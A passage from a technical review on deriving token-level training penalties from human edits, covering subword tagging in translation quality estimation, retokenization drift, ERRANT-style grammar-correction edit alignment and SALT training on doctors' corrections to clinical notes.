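| With subword tags | 0.334 | 0.924 | 96.20% |

The tags helped most with minor errors, where accuracy rose from 92.18% to 96.36%. On critical errors, the version with sentence scores did slightly better, at 96.95% against 96.48%.

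The experiment shows that subword tags carry useful information, but not that aligning subwords is better than aligning words and projecting the marks onto subwords, because Glushkova and colleagues did not test the second method. Their setup also tolerates tagging errors, because COMET receives the tags as input and can learn how much to rely on them, whereas a training penalty applies to every marked token, including those marked by accident.

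### Languages with longer words

Some languages express in one word what English spreads over several, so a mark on a word covers more tokens. In *INDICQE-APE*, Kanojia, Deoghare and colleagues (2026) assembled 126,754 machine translations in nine language pairs, eight of which involve a South Asian language. Earlier projects had released OK and BAD tags for 38,616 of these translations, and Kanojia and colleagues made tags for another 40,685 by comparing the translations with their post-edits.

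They followed WMT's tagging rule. For the tags, they specify a "whitespace alignment" rather than a particular alignment program. To check the method, they used it to recreate existing tags for 33,119 translations. The new tags matched the released ones with a Matthews correlation of 0.963 over 633,988 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The correlation was lowest for Malayalam, at 0.898. It was 0.929 for Marathi and between 0.969 and 0.973 for the three pairs that translate into English.

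The choice of word tokenizer made a large difference. IndicNLP, a toolkit for Indian languages, split the text into exactly the same words as the released data for 96.0% of translations overall and for all of those in Malayalam. Moses, the usual choice in translation research, did so for 66.0% overall and only 31.3% in Malayalam. Anyone who splits the text with Moses and assigns the released tags in order could easily attach them to the wrong words.

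Kanojia and colleagues also counted subword tokens per word, using the tokenizer of XLM-R, the multilingual model on which COMET is built.

| Language of the translation | Subword tokens per word |
|---|---|
| English | 1.37–1.41 |
| Hindi | 1.59 |
| Marathi | 1.98 |
| Gujarati | 2.00 |
| Tamil, Telugu | 2.43 |
| Malayalam | 2.55 |

Across the seven pairs with released tags, agreement fell as the number of tokens per word rose, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.927. Kanojia and colleagues attribute this to word structure. In a language like Malayalam, one wrong ending is enough for a long word to be tagged BAD.

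That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only seven pairs, and three of them have English translations with almost the same number of tokens per word. Those three also take their tags from a single collection, MLQE-PE, so their high agreement could partly reflect how that collection was labeled. Tamil doesn't fit the pattern well, since its agreement is higher than Marathi's even though its words are split into more tokens. Because the old and new tags follow the same rule, even perfect agreement would show only that the tags can be reproduced, not that they mark real errors.

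The problem with long words remains whatever causes the disagreement. If an editor corrects only the ending of a Malayalam word, a word alignment marks the whole word, and the "any" rule then marks all of its subword tokens. Similarly, Kanojia and colleagues score automatic corrections mainly by character edits because a word-based score counts a one-letter change to an ending as a whole wrong word. But the effect on that score isn't always larger in languages with longer words. For uncorrected translations, the word-based edit rate is about 24% higher than the character-based rate in both Malayalam and Hindi.

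### Penalty per word and penalty per token

Suppose an editor rejects two words in a 100-token response: "mild", which is one token, and the drug name "salbutamol", which the tokenizer splits into `_sal`, `but`, `am` and `ol`. If every marked token has the same penalty, the total penalty on "salbutamol" is four times that on "mild". Averaging the penalties can change this ratio, depending on which tokens the trainer averages over.

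| How the loss combines the tokens | Weight of "mild" | Weight of "salbutamol" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 |
| Average over the response's 100 tokens | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average over the 5 marked tokens | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average within each word, then over the 2 words | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the last method gives the two words equal weight. Averaging over the whole response also makes the penalty for a word smaller in longer responses. The weighted DPO that Yu and colleagues used for image descriptions also weights words unequally within a response, because a corrected word's weight grows with its number of tokens.

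A sum isn't necessarily unfair to long words. The probability of a word is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

log P(salbutamol) = log p(`_sal`) + log p(`but`) + log p(`am`) + log p(`ol`),

where each p takes the preceding tokens into account. Penalizing the sum means penalizing the word once, as a unit. How hard this pushes on each token depends on the form of the penalty.

Training can lower log p directly, or it can minimize −log(1 − p), which is known as an unlikelihood loss. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The first penalty pushes the token's score down with a force of 1 − p, and the second with a force of p. Once a model has written `_sal`, the rest of the drug name is nearly certain, so the probabilities might look like this:

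| Token | Probability | Push from log p | Push from −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_sal` | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| `but` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| `am` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| `ol` | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Total | | 0.78 | 3.22 |

With log p, about 90% of the push falls on `_sal`, the token where the model chose the drug. The three tokens that only complete the spelling add little at first, but they add more as training lowers their probabilities. With the unlikelihood loss, about 91% of the push falls on those three tokens. A model trained this way could keep choosing salbutamol and become worse at spelling it. Dividing by four reduces the total but doesn't change the proportions, so marking only the first wrong token works better here.

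No choice of weights can make the split completely irrelevant, as Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, proved for a simplified model. Consider a model that can write only four strings, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and a training step on "ab". If each string is a single token, one list of four scores determines all the probabilities. A step of size λ on "ab" also changes the score of every other string s by −λP(s), so the ratio between "ba" and "bb" changes:

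change in log(P(ba)/P(bb)) = λ(P(bb) − P(ba)).

If each letter is a token, the step changes the scores for the first letter and the scores for the second letter when the first is "a". It doesn't change the scores after "b", which alone determine the ratio between "ba" and "bb". So unless those two strings are equally likely, the two versions of the model can agree only if neither changes. A real language model shares its parameters between contexts, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

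Dong and Qin therefore measured the effect in real models too. They took model-written answers, split some tokens in two without changing the text, and compared the resulting training updates. In a small model learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 changed the update 0.556 times as much as replacing the answers with a different batch. Splitting the earliest possible token in each answer changed it 1.65 times as much as splitting the latest. The effect remained under all five training objectives they tried, including one that averages over an answer's tokens.

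### Text that encodes differently the second time

A mask is useful only if it refers to the tokens the model wrote. Corrected drafts often reach the trainer as plain text, which the trainer has to encode again. The tokenizer always encodes the same text into the same tokens, but a model can produce that text with different ones. According to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), models give some probability to token sequences that the tokenizer never produces and that never occur in their training data. Even the string "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible encodings.

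In an example from *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes "having" as `h` and `aving`, but the tokenizer encodes the same word as `hav` and `ing`. Penalizing the re-encoded word would lower the probability of two tokens the model never generated. vLLM's post *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the problem its name.

Dong and Qin checked how often this happens by sampling 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings. Re-encoding changed 4.1% or 5.2% of the smallest model's answers to school math problems, depending on the prompt format. In every other setting it changed at most 0.39% of answers, and it never affected more than 0.08% of the tokens.

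At those rates, the direct effect on training is probably small. Dong and Qin also ran 18 pairs of training runs in which one run of each pair had a tenth of its tokens split, a far higher rate of change than re-encoding produced. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, but its average lead was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

A changed mask is more fragile because one difference can misplace every mark after it. Suppose the model wrote `T` and `he`, and the tokenizer merges them into `The`. A mask made from the re-encoded text is then one entry too short for the original tokens, and every later mark lands one token too early. Of the 274 differences that Dong and Qin found, 209 changed the number of tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) warns that re-encoding can cause a length-mismatch error. An error is better than padding the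 mask to the right length, because the program would then penalize the wrong tokens.

Re-encoding can also go wrong because the text itself has changed. He et al. describe chat software that drops a marker from an earlier turn, and programs that repair the format of a model's output before passing it on. An editing tool that removes double spaces or straightens quotation marks would have a similar effect on a corrected draft. Tokens can also change where two passages are joined. When Dong and Qin encoded a model's text together with a calculator's output, the tokens changed at 19 of 8,564 boundaries, each time because an equals sign merged with the decimal point or minus sign after it.

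The obvious remedy is to save the token IDs when the model writes them. vLLM, which is software for running language models, can now return them along with the text. LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, calls the principle "token-in, token-out", meaning that the trainer should evaluate exactly the tokens that the model read and wrote. *ProRL Agent* (2026) follows it by passing token IDs through the whole training process. *T1* (2026), which trains models to work in a computer terminal, applies its loss only to tokens the model sampled.

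In a conversation with several turns, the software between the model and the user may have re-encoded the first answer before the model wrote the second. He and colleagues point out that restoring the original tokens then changes the context in which the model chose its second answer. Their system joins two turns into one training example only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise starts a new example.

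Saving the model's token IDs doesn't remove the mismatch, because the editor's version exists only as text and must be tokenized. If the model wrote "having" as `h` and `aving`, and the tokenizer splits the editor's unchanged "having" differently, a direct comparison of token IDs still marks the word as changed. Character offsets avoid this because the program compares the two texts as words, finds "having" in both, and uses the saved tokens only to work out which character positions each token covers.

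## Grouping changes into edits in grammar correction

Correcting "look at the TV" to "watch TV" fixes two mistakes, one with the verb and one with the article. A changed mask shows only that three words in a row were wrong. Grammar correction tools therefore group changes into edits, each of which pairs a stretch of the original with the words that replace it. Teachers can use these edits as feedback, and researchers use them to score correction programs by counting how many of a program's edits a human annotator also made.

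Grouping alone doesn't change which words get a penalty, because marked words stay marked when a program joins them into one edit. But grammar correction tools also align the texts differently, and their developers have measured how closely their edits match those marked by people.

### Searching for the edits a person marked

*Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) describes a program that corrected "feeds word into" to "feeds a word into". The contest's official scoring script used a word diff, which classified the change as inserting "a". The annotator had recorded the same correction as replacing "word" with "a word", so the script marked the program's correction wrong.

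Their own scorer, MaxMatch, searches for the description of a correction that best matches the annotator's:

1. Fill in the Levenshtein table and keep every path with the fewest edits. Together these paths form a lattice, a network in which each link keeps, inserts, deletes or substitutes one word and costs 1.
2. Add longer links that combine neighboring ones. Each must contain at least one change and at most u unchanged words, and it costs as much as its parts.
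3. If a link matches a human edit exactly, change its cost to −(u + 1) × E, where E is the number of links in the lattice.
4. Find the cheapest path through the lattice.

In the example, u is 2 and the lattice has 15 links, so the link that replaces "word" with "a word" has a weight of −45. The weights of the other links on a path can never add up to enough to cancel that, so the path with the lowest total weight always contains as many human edits as possible.

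Dahlmeier and Ng rescored five teams' entries using F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's edits that match human ones) with recall (the share of human edits that the program found). The best team's score rose from 21.12 to 23.00 because MaxMatch found 155 valid edits, compared with 141 found by the official script.

MaxMatch can't produce training marks from a draft and its correction alone, because it needs a person's list of edits to search for. Its edits can also include unchanged words. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) gives the example of a program that wrongly turns "is a cat" into "are a cats". MaxMatch treats this as one wrong edit of three words, since it prefers paths with fewer links, and a mask made from that edit would mark the unchanged "a". Counting two mistakes as one also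 inflates scores. MaxMatch gave the twelve teams in a 2014 contest up to 4.3 points more than a simpler scorer did.

### Costs that depend on grammar

Felice, Bryant and Briscoe (2016), in *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments*, find edits without a human list. They use the usual table, with a cost of 1 for an insertion or a deletion. The cost of a substitution is the sum of three parts:

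- **Lemma:** 0 if the two words share a dictionary form or are closely related, like "met" and "meeting", and 0.499 otherwise.
- **Part of speech:** 0 if it is the same, 0.25 if it differs but both are content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs), and 0.5 otherwise.
- **Characters:** the share of characters that differ, from 0 to 1.

The sum is always below 2, so substituting one word for another adds less to the edit distance than deleting one and inserting the other. A difference only in capitalization adds nothing.

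Substituting one word for an unrelated one costs close to 2, the value at which an alignment finds the longest common subsequence, so for such words the method behaves much like a word diff. In the asthma edit, three substitutions cost about 4.8, while keeping "asthma" costs 4, so "asthma" stays unmarked. "Evidence" also stays unmarked in the fracture sentence.

Unlike a word diff, the method also pairs old words with their replacements. Substituting "hypotension" for "hypertension" adds only about 0.67 to the edit distance, because both are nouns and most of their letters match. A trainer needs such pairs to find the first wrong token within a replaced word.

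Felice and colleagues also added transpositions, which reorder a run of words. The standard Damerau-Levenshtein distance allows two neighboring units to swap places, while their version allows a run of n words to be reordered in any way that leaves no word in its original position. Such a reordering adds n − 1 to the distance.

If a phrase of k words changes places with one of m words, the transposition adds k + m − 1 to the edit distance. Deleting the shorter phrase and reinserting it adds twice the smaller of k and m. The transposition therefore adds less only if the two phrases have the same length, and the two options tie if the lengths differ by one.

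- In "chronic mild asthma", the adjectives change places at a cost of 1, and the alignment marks both, while a word diff marks only one.
- In "no fever but cough", "no" moves past two words, so the options tie at a cost of 2. One marks "no", and the other marks "no", "fever" and "but".
- In the clinic sentence, transpositions don't help, because the editor also dropped "to" and the rearranged stretches no longer contain the same words.

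### The merging rules

Apart from transpositions, the alignment handles at most one word on each side at a time, so the change from "look at" to "watch" becomes a substitution and a deletion. Felice and colleagues wrote ten rules for joining such operations. Bryant and colleagues built on this method to make the ERRor ANnotation Toolkit (ERRANT), which also labels each edit, for example as "verb tense" or "spelling".

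| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| A kept word always ends a group | |
| A punctuation change joins a change of capitals after it | ", we" → ". We" |
| A transposition stays separate | "only can" → "can only" |
| A possessive ending joins the change before it | "freinds" → "friend 's" |
| Changes that only add or remove a space join | "sub way" → "subway" |
| A substitution between words with over 70% of characters in common stays separate, unless the word before has the same part of speech | "writting" → "writing" |
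| A substitution directly after another stays separate | |
| Neighboring changes join if they include a content word | "On the other hand" → "In addition" |
| Neighboring changes to the same part of speech join | "because of" → "for" |
| A determiner, such as "the", at the end of a group stays separate | "the" → "their" |

A kept word always ends a group, so merging never adds a word to the mask of changed words. Only a transposition marks words that appear in both versions.

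ERRANT reports where each edit starts and ends in the original, which makes the mask easy to build. In an example from ERRANT's documentation, "This are gramamtical sentence" becomes "This is a grammatical sentence". The edits to "are" and "gramamtical" each cover one word. The edit that inserts "a" starts and ends at the same position, so it covers no original word and adds nothing to the mask.

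### A learner's sentence in both alignments

In slides about the ERRANT toolkit, Bryant and colleagues compare it with plain Levenshtein on the sentence "He only can look at the TV in the night", corrected to "He can only watch TV at night".

| Original word | Plain Levenshtein | ERRANT | Group in ERRANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | kept | kept | |
| only | deleted | transposed | "only can" → "can only" |
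| can | kept | transposed | "only can" → "can only" |
| look | deleted | becomes "watch" | "look at" → "watch" |
| at | becomes "only" | deleted | "look at" → "watch" |
| the | becomes "watch" | deleted | "the" deleted |
| TV | kept | kept | |
| in | deleted | becomes "at" | "in" → "at" |
| the | becomes "at" | deleted | "the" deleted |
| night | kept | kept | |

The Levenshtein distance is 6, and six alignments have this distance. They all mark the same six words but pair them differently, and the one in the slides replaces "the" with "watch". Using linguistic costs selects the sensible pairs. Replacing "in" with "at" has a cost of 1.499 because both are prepositions, while replacing "the" with "at" has a cost of at least 1.7.

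ERRANT's five edits are close to what a teacher would write in the margin: word order, verb, article, preposition, article. (Read strictly in order of priority, the rule about content words would also pull "the" into the group with "look at", but the published result keeps it separate.)

For a trainer, however, ERRANT's mask is slightly worse, because the transposition adds "can" and brings the total to seven marked words. The model went wrong when it wrote "only" after "He". After "He only", "can" was a reasonable continuation, and the editor kept it. A trainer could avoid this by marking just the first word of a transposition.

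The groups are more useful for deciding how much weight each word gets. Once the model had written "look", "at" was the natural next word, so the mistake was really in "look". A trainer could average the penalties within each edit so that longer edits don't count for more. Alternatively, it could put more weight on the first word of each edit, as *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* does with ERRANT's edits.

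### Agreement with human edit boundaries

Felice and colleagues tested their method on learners' essays in which annotators had marked each edit by hand. An automatic edit counted as correct only if its boundaries matched the annotators'. Plain Levenshtein alignment had F1 scores between 48 and 59.

Part of that disagreement was only about notation. Annotators sometimes recorded "has eating" as changed to "was eating", and sometimes just "has" as changed to "was". Felice and colleagues trimmed unchanged words from both ends of the human edits, which raised the Levenshtein scores to between 60 and 63 without changing the alignment. The table uses these trimmed edits. Two annotators corrected the 2014 test set separately. FCE is a collection of essays by learners of English.

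| Alignment and grouping | CoNLL 2013 | CoNLL 2014, first annotator | CoNLL 2014, second annotator | FCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein, nothing merged | 62.29 | 60.40 | 62.98 | 63.30 |
| Levenshtein, all neighboring changes merged | 70.42 | 72.92 | 76.39 | 73.59 |
| Linguistic costs, nothing merged | 70.51 | 66.81 | 69.16 | 72.45 |
| Linguistic costs, all neighboring changes merged | 70.54 | 74.51 | 77.61 | 74.60 |
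| Linguistic costs, ten rules | 82.50 | 78.43 | 84.92 | 84.79 |

The ten rules do best on every test set, but the methods in the last three rows all start from the same alignment, so they mark the same words. The rules' gain of 12 to 16 points over merging nothing therefore makes no difference to a trainer who gives every marked word the same penalty.

The two rows that merge all neighboring changes are more informative about the mask. When a program merges everything between kept words, its edits depend almost entirely on which words the alignment kept. Linguistic costs raise the score in these rows by only 0.1 to 1.6 points, which suggests that they seldom change which words are marked in learners' sentences, although gains and losses could partly cancel out. In the two training collections of essays, 72% to 82% of the edits have at most one word on each side, so the alignment has few chances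 to go wrong.

The ten rules did worse on longer edits, finding between 21% and 50% of the human edits that had more than one word on either side. Some failures come from words with two mistakes. For instance, the rule about spaces joins "wide spread" into "widespread" but doesn't apply to "wide spraed".

It's hard to say how close a score of 85 is to the best possible, because human annotators also differ from each other. The second annotator of the 2014 test set made 39% more edits than the first on almost the same sentences. For this reason, Felice and colleagues think their scores understate the method's quality.

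Five researchers rated at least 95% of the labels ERRANT gave to 200 edits as "Good" or "Acceptable". Bryant and colleagues had told them to disregard whether they agreed with the edit boundaries, so the figure doesn't measure how well ERRANT groups changes into edits.

Bryant and colleagues also replaced the human edit boundaries in the 2014 contest with ERRANT's and found no statistically significant difference in the teams' scores. They concluded that the automatic edits were as good as the human ones. But with the paper's own scorer, all twelve teams scored slightly higher against the automatic edits, so the two sets aren't quite interchangeable.

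### Dependence on a parser and a language

ERRANT uses spaCy, a language processing library, to find each word's part of speech and dictionary form. When a new version of spaCy began to tag auxiliary verbs separately from other verbs, the developers had to rewrite some of ERRANT's merging rules to maintain its scores, according to its change log. An earlier ERRANT update simplified the costs and revised the rules, which raised F1 on the FCE test set from 84.85 to 85.55 and cut the running time from 300 seconds to 45. Anyone who stores training marks made with ERRANT should therefore record the versions of both programs.

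The official toolkit supports only English. To adapt it to another language, developers have to decide how to split text into words, which parts of speech to use and which error types to define (*Chinese Grammatical Error Correction*, 2025). Qiu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* that adaptations for different languages made these choices inconsistently. The German, Korean and Chinese versions use different taggers, and one Chinese version compares single characters without using parts of speech. A difference in scores between two languages may therefore come from the tools rather than the correction programs.

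Qiu and colleagues rebuilt ERRANT on Stanza, a library that analyzes more than 70 languages in the same format, and applied it to English, German, Czech, Korean and Chinese. Two of their tests don't use grammar. An edit is a word order error if both sides contain the same words, and a word boundary error if both sides are identical once the spaces are removed. ERRANT still compares sentences one to one, so if an editor splits a sentence in two, the program may pair the wrong sentences.

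In some languages, edits need units smaller than the word. Korean errors often affect a single morpheme, such as a case ending, but *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes that the existing annotation labels whole words and uses a priority rule to choose one error type when a word contains several. A mask made from these labels penalizes the correct stem along with the wrong ending, as in Malayalam.

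*Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) groups changes in Arabic text without using part-of-speech rules to merge them. Its program aligns words with a weighted Levenshtein distance, then repeatedly joins or splits neighboring words when that lowers the total distance. It then aligns the characters within each pair of words. Every correction must be attached to a word of the original, so adding a missing full stop at the end becomes an edit to the last word. The edit therefore marks a word that the editor kept, as WMT's later labels for omissions do.

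### Edits that depend on each other at a distance

ERRANT never groups changes across a kept word, but some corrections work only when made together. *Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (2026) gives the German example "Er fang die Arbeit am", corrected to "Er fängt die Arbeit an" ("He begins the work"). The verb "anfangen" splits into "fängt" and "an", with the kept words "die Arbeit" between them. The next table shows the sentence's perplexity, which is lower for less surprising text.

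| Corrections made | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| none | 1312.5 |
| "fängt" only | 155.1 |
| "an" only | 1736.0 |
| both | 112.8 |

The correction to "an" seems to make the sentence worse when judged alone. The method therefore groups edits that are close in the text and in the sentence's grammatical structure, even if unchanged words separate them, and measures their combined effect. A trainer who uses perplexity to filter out unnecessary edits, as Yang and colleagues did with translation labels, would need similar groups, or the filter could leave "am" unmarked.

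### Freer rewriting by language models

Language models often change more than the grammar when they correct a sentence. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) uses one prompt that only asks for a correction and another that lets the model restructure clauses and swap synonyms, and asks for wording noticeably different from a minimal correction. Aligning the second prompt's output with the original sentence would mark many words that were never wrong. Human annotators can cause the same problem. Felice and colleagues found that some had selected whole paragraphs or essays as a single edit, with comments such as "Rewrite in the 3rd person".

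ERRANT's scorer also has trouble with free rewriting because it accepts an edit only if it matches a reference edit exactly. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) shows a rewrite in which ERRANT accepts one of four edits. The paper's alternative, UOT-ERRANT, represents each edit numerically and gives partial credit to edits with similar effects. When the systems being ranked included fluent rewriters, UOT-ERRANT agreed with human rankings better than any other edit-based method, but methods that compare whole sentences or short word sequences agreed better still. On another dataset, UOT-ERRANT had the second-highest rank correlation among the methods that use references, but the lowest Pearson correlation.

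UOT-ERRANT changes how a scorer compares edits, but it still takes those edits from ERRANT's alignment. Partial credit can reduce the score penalty for a harmless paraphrase, but the paraphrased words stay marked in the mask. Early versions of ERRANT also sometimes ran out of memory on long sentence pairs with little in common. The developers fixed this by changing the order in which the program explores tied alignments, and report that this barely changed the results.

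## Doctors' edits to clinical notes

Doctors who correct a machine-written note usually leave most of it alone, which makes alignment easier than for a free rewrite. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained a summarizer on such corrections using Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training (SALT). SALT aligns each draft with the doctor's version, then makes the draft's kept words more likely and its changed words less likely.

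### The notes

The summarizer was T5-small, a language model that Yao and colleagues had first trained on 63,000 conversations between doctors and patients. It wrote each note one section at a time. Most sections averaged 4 to 10 words, and the longest, the doctor's assessment, averaged about 30.

Doctors and scribes then used the drafts in an app and corrected them as part of their normal work, with no instructions on how to edit. This gave 215 notes from 10 physicians. The training set contained 70 of them, ten from each of seven physicians, which yielded 1,279 pairs of a drafted section and its corrected version. On average, the alignment marked 6.17% of the tokens as changed.

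The paper prints three real edits. In two, the draft "chest pain" becomes "Confirms chest pain" for one patient and "Denies chest pain" for another. In the third, "Fish oil" becomes "Fish oil 2 capsules twice a day". All three edits only add words, so the draft's changed mask is empty.

### Two losses and four groups of tokens

The alignment divides the tokens of the two texts into four groups.

| Text | Tokens | Aim of training | Loss for each token |
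|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | changed or deleted | less likely | −log(1 − p) |
| Draft | kept | more likely | −log p |
| Edited note | new | more likely | −log p |
| Edited note | kept | more likely | −log p |

Here p is the token's probability given the conversation and the preceding tokens of the same text. The total loss is a weighted sum over the four groups, and in the main experiments all the weights have the same size.

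The printed formulas don't quite match this description. One penalizes the words the doctor added, which are supposed to become more likely. The paper also gives the weight for changed draft tokens as −1, which would turn their penalty into a reward. The trained models did repeat fewer of the removed words, so the code presumably matches the description, but anyone who reimplements SALT should check the signs.

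Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this penalty, the unlikelihood loss, in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the word sequences they counted in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They penalized tokens that had already occurred, so they didn't need alignment to find them.

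Their formula for the gradient also shows that penalizing one token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely of the others therefore gains the most, whether or not it is correct.

SALT applies the same loss to every token of the edited note, so with equal weights the alignment matters only for the draft. There, wrongly marking a kept word as changed turns a reward into a penalty. This does more harm than the same error in Guo and colleagues' method, which gives kept words a weight of zero.

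Rewarding the draft's kept words also causes a problem when the draft omits a word. When a doctor changes "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain", the edited note trains the model to begin with "Denies", while the draft trains it to begin with "chest". The two rewards conflict right where the draft made its mistake. Giving kept draft words a weight of zero would remove the conflict, and the model could still learn those words from the edited note.

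### The aspirin example

Yao and colleagues illustrate the alignment with the draft "patient takes one aspirin daily", edited to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Their mask of the draft's changed words is 0 1 1 0 1, with zeros for "patient" and "aspirin", which the edit keeps.

With Levenshtein costs, this mask depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Eleven alignments have the minimum cost of 5. Six of them keep "aspirin" and five mark it as changed. The table shows one of each.

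| patient | takes | one | aspirin | daily | Inserted | Changed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kept | becomes "doesn't" | becomes "want" | kept | deleted | "to", "take" | 0 1 1 0 1 |
| kept | becomes "doesn't" | becomes "want" | becomes "to" | becomes "take" | "aspirin" | 0 1 1 1 1 |

A backtrace that checks substitutions first, as NLTK's does, pairs "daily" with "aspirin" and penalizes the drug name, whereas one that checks deletions first removes "daily" and keeps "aspirin".

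Yao and colleagues used the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, whose scores can break the tie, but they don't say which scores they chose. Two examples show how much this choice matters. Third Bit's *Pairwise Sequence Alignment*, a programming lesson, uses 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a gap. Abydos, a Python library, defaults to 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, which the table combines with a gap score of −1.

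| Match, mismatch, gap | "aspirin" kept | "aspirin" changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −1 (Levenshtein) | −5 | −5 | tie |
| 1, −1, −1 | −3 | −4 | kept |
| 2, −1, −1 (Third Bit) | −1 | −3 | kept |
| 1, 0, −1 (Abydos) | −1 | 0 | penalized |

As with "evidence" in the fracture sentence, the alignment keeps "aspirin" whenever a gap costs less than a substitution.

The mask also marks "takes", although the edited note contains "take". This mark is in the right place for training, even though a person comparing the notes might say that the doctor kept the verb and negated it. The draft's error begins right after "patient", where it says that the patient takes the drug. Both texts begin with "patient", so the penalty on "takes" and the reward for "doesn't" affect the same choice of next word.

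A method that matches words by their stems, like TER-Plus, would count "takes" as kept. SALT would then make "takes" more likely after "patient" and penalize only "one" and "daily". The model would learn to leave out the dose but still report that the patient takes aspirin.

The penalty on "one" has a weaker justification. No edited note shows what should follow "patient takes", so the probability "one" loses goes to words that were already likely there, perhaps "two". The reward for "aspirin" also does some harm, because it makes the word more likely after "patient takes one", in a statement the doctor rejected.

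Yao and colleagues tried only this one alignment algorithm. They suggest recording the doctors' edits directly instead, or limiting the alignment to medical terms so that training concentrates on important words. That limit would probably leave "takes" unpenalized in the aspirin sentence.

### What the penalties added

Yao and colleagues compared SALT with ordinary likelihood training on the edited notes. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the model's note shares with the reference, and the concept score does the same for medical terms. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals from five random samples of the training data.

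| Further training | ROUGE-1, doctors' edited notes | Concepts, doctors' edited notes | ROUGE-1, original notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.07 |
| Edited notes only (likelihood) | 57.77 ± 0.28 | 61.02 ± 1.06 | 34.27 ± 0.21 |
| Drafts only | 57.57 ± 0.66 | 61.09 ± 1.33 | 34.47 ± 0.44 |
| Both (SALT) | 58.39 ± 0.57 | 62.13 ± 1.03 | 34.79 ± 0.30 |
| Edited notes plus some original notes | 59.57 ± 0.47 | 62.52 ± 0.98 | 35.55 ± 0.32 |

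SALT's ROUGE-1 score on the edited notes is 0.62 points higher than that of likelihood training, but the intervals overlap. If the runs were independent, the interval for the difference would be about 0.62 ± 0.64, which just includes zero. The evidence is a little better on the original notes, where SALT lost less of what the model had learned. Mixing in some of the original training data helped about three times as much on the edited notes as SALT did. Yao and colleagues got their best score, 60.43, by also using SALT on that older data, with independently written notes in place of edits.

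Changing the weight of the words the doctor added made almost no difference. A higher weight gave 57.84, a lower one gave 57.70, and equal weights gave 57.77.

Another measure, closer to the purpose of the penalties, separately counts the words in the new output that the doctor had removed, added or kept. SALT's output contained 5% fewer of the removed words than the output from likelihood training, but also 7% fewer of the added words. The results were better for medical concepts, with 1% fewer of the removed concepts and 7% more of the added ones.

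This count treats a word as "removed" only if it is absent from the edited note. It doesn't use the alignment, so it is a useful check for wrongly penalized words like "aspirin". SALT produced 3% more of the words found in both versions, so there is no sign that it suppressed many words the doctors had kept.

With the larger model T5-large, SALT's advantage on the edited notes disappeared. Likelihood training scored 64.28 and SALT 63.47, and their concept scores were almost equal. But the doctors had corrected drafts by T5-small, so many of the words SALT penalized may have been ones the larger model would not have written.

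### The comparison with DPO

SALT requires an alignment between the draft and the edited note, while direct preference optimization (DPO) requires only the doctor's preference for the edited note over the draft. Yao and colleagues compared the two on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older language model. METEOR is the word-matching measure from translation, and β controls how strongly DPO keeps the model near its starting point.

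| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Edited note favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.381 | 0.203 | 0.292 | 36.8% |
| SALT | 0.394 | 0.215 | 0.320 | 59.1% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.210 | 0.301 | 48.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.372 | 0.191 | 0.291 | 53.2% |

The last column is the share of test pairs in which training helped the edited note more than the draft. SALT did best on every measure. DPO's ROUGE-1 was slightly lower than that of likelihood training at both settings, although the paper describes DPO as better.

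Yao and colleagues think DPO did badly because it penalizes the whole draft, including the many words that both versions share. Of the shared words, though, DPO penalizes only those that come after the first change. It compares log P(edited note) with log P(draft), and each is a sum over tokens. Until the texts diverge, every token has the same context in both, so its two terms are equal and cancel. In the aspirin example, "patient" cancels but "aspirin" doesn't, because DPO raises its probability after "patient doesn't want to take" and lowers it after "patient takes one".

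Penalizing shared words can help when the draft omitted a word. When "chest pain" becomes "Denies chest pain", DPO makes "chest" less likely as the first word, as the doctor wanted, whereas SALT's training on the draft makes it more likely. DPO also makes "pain" less likely after "chest", which is undesirable, and rewarding "pain" after "Denies chest" only partly offsets this.

If shared words were the main problem, DPO should do worse when the edits are small. Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) provide a partial test in *SYNFAC-EDIT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 insert errors into reference summaries of clinical notes, then trained smaller models to prefer the originals. They measured the overlap between the original and edited summaries with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest common subsequence. GPT-4 made smaller changes, with an overlap of 0.84 compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5. The table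 gives the change in ROUGE-L points relative to likelihood training.

| Model | Edits | DPO | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
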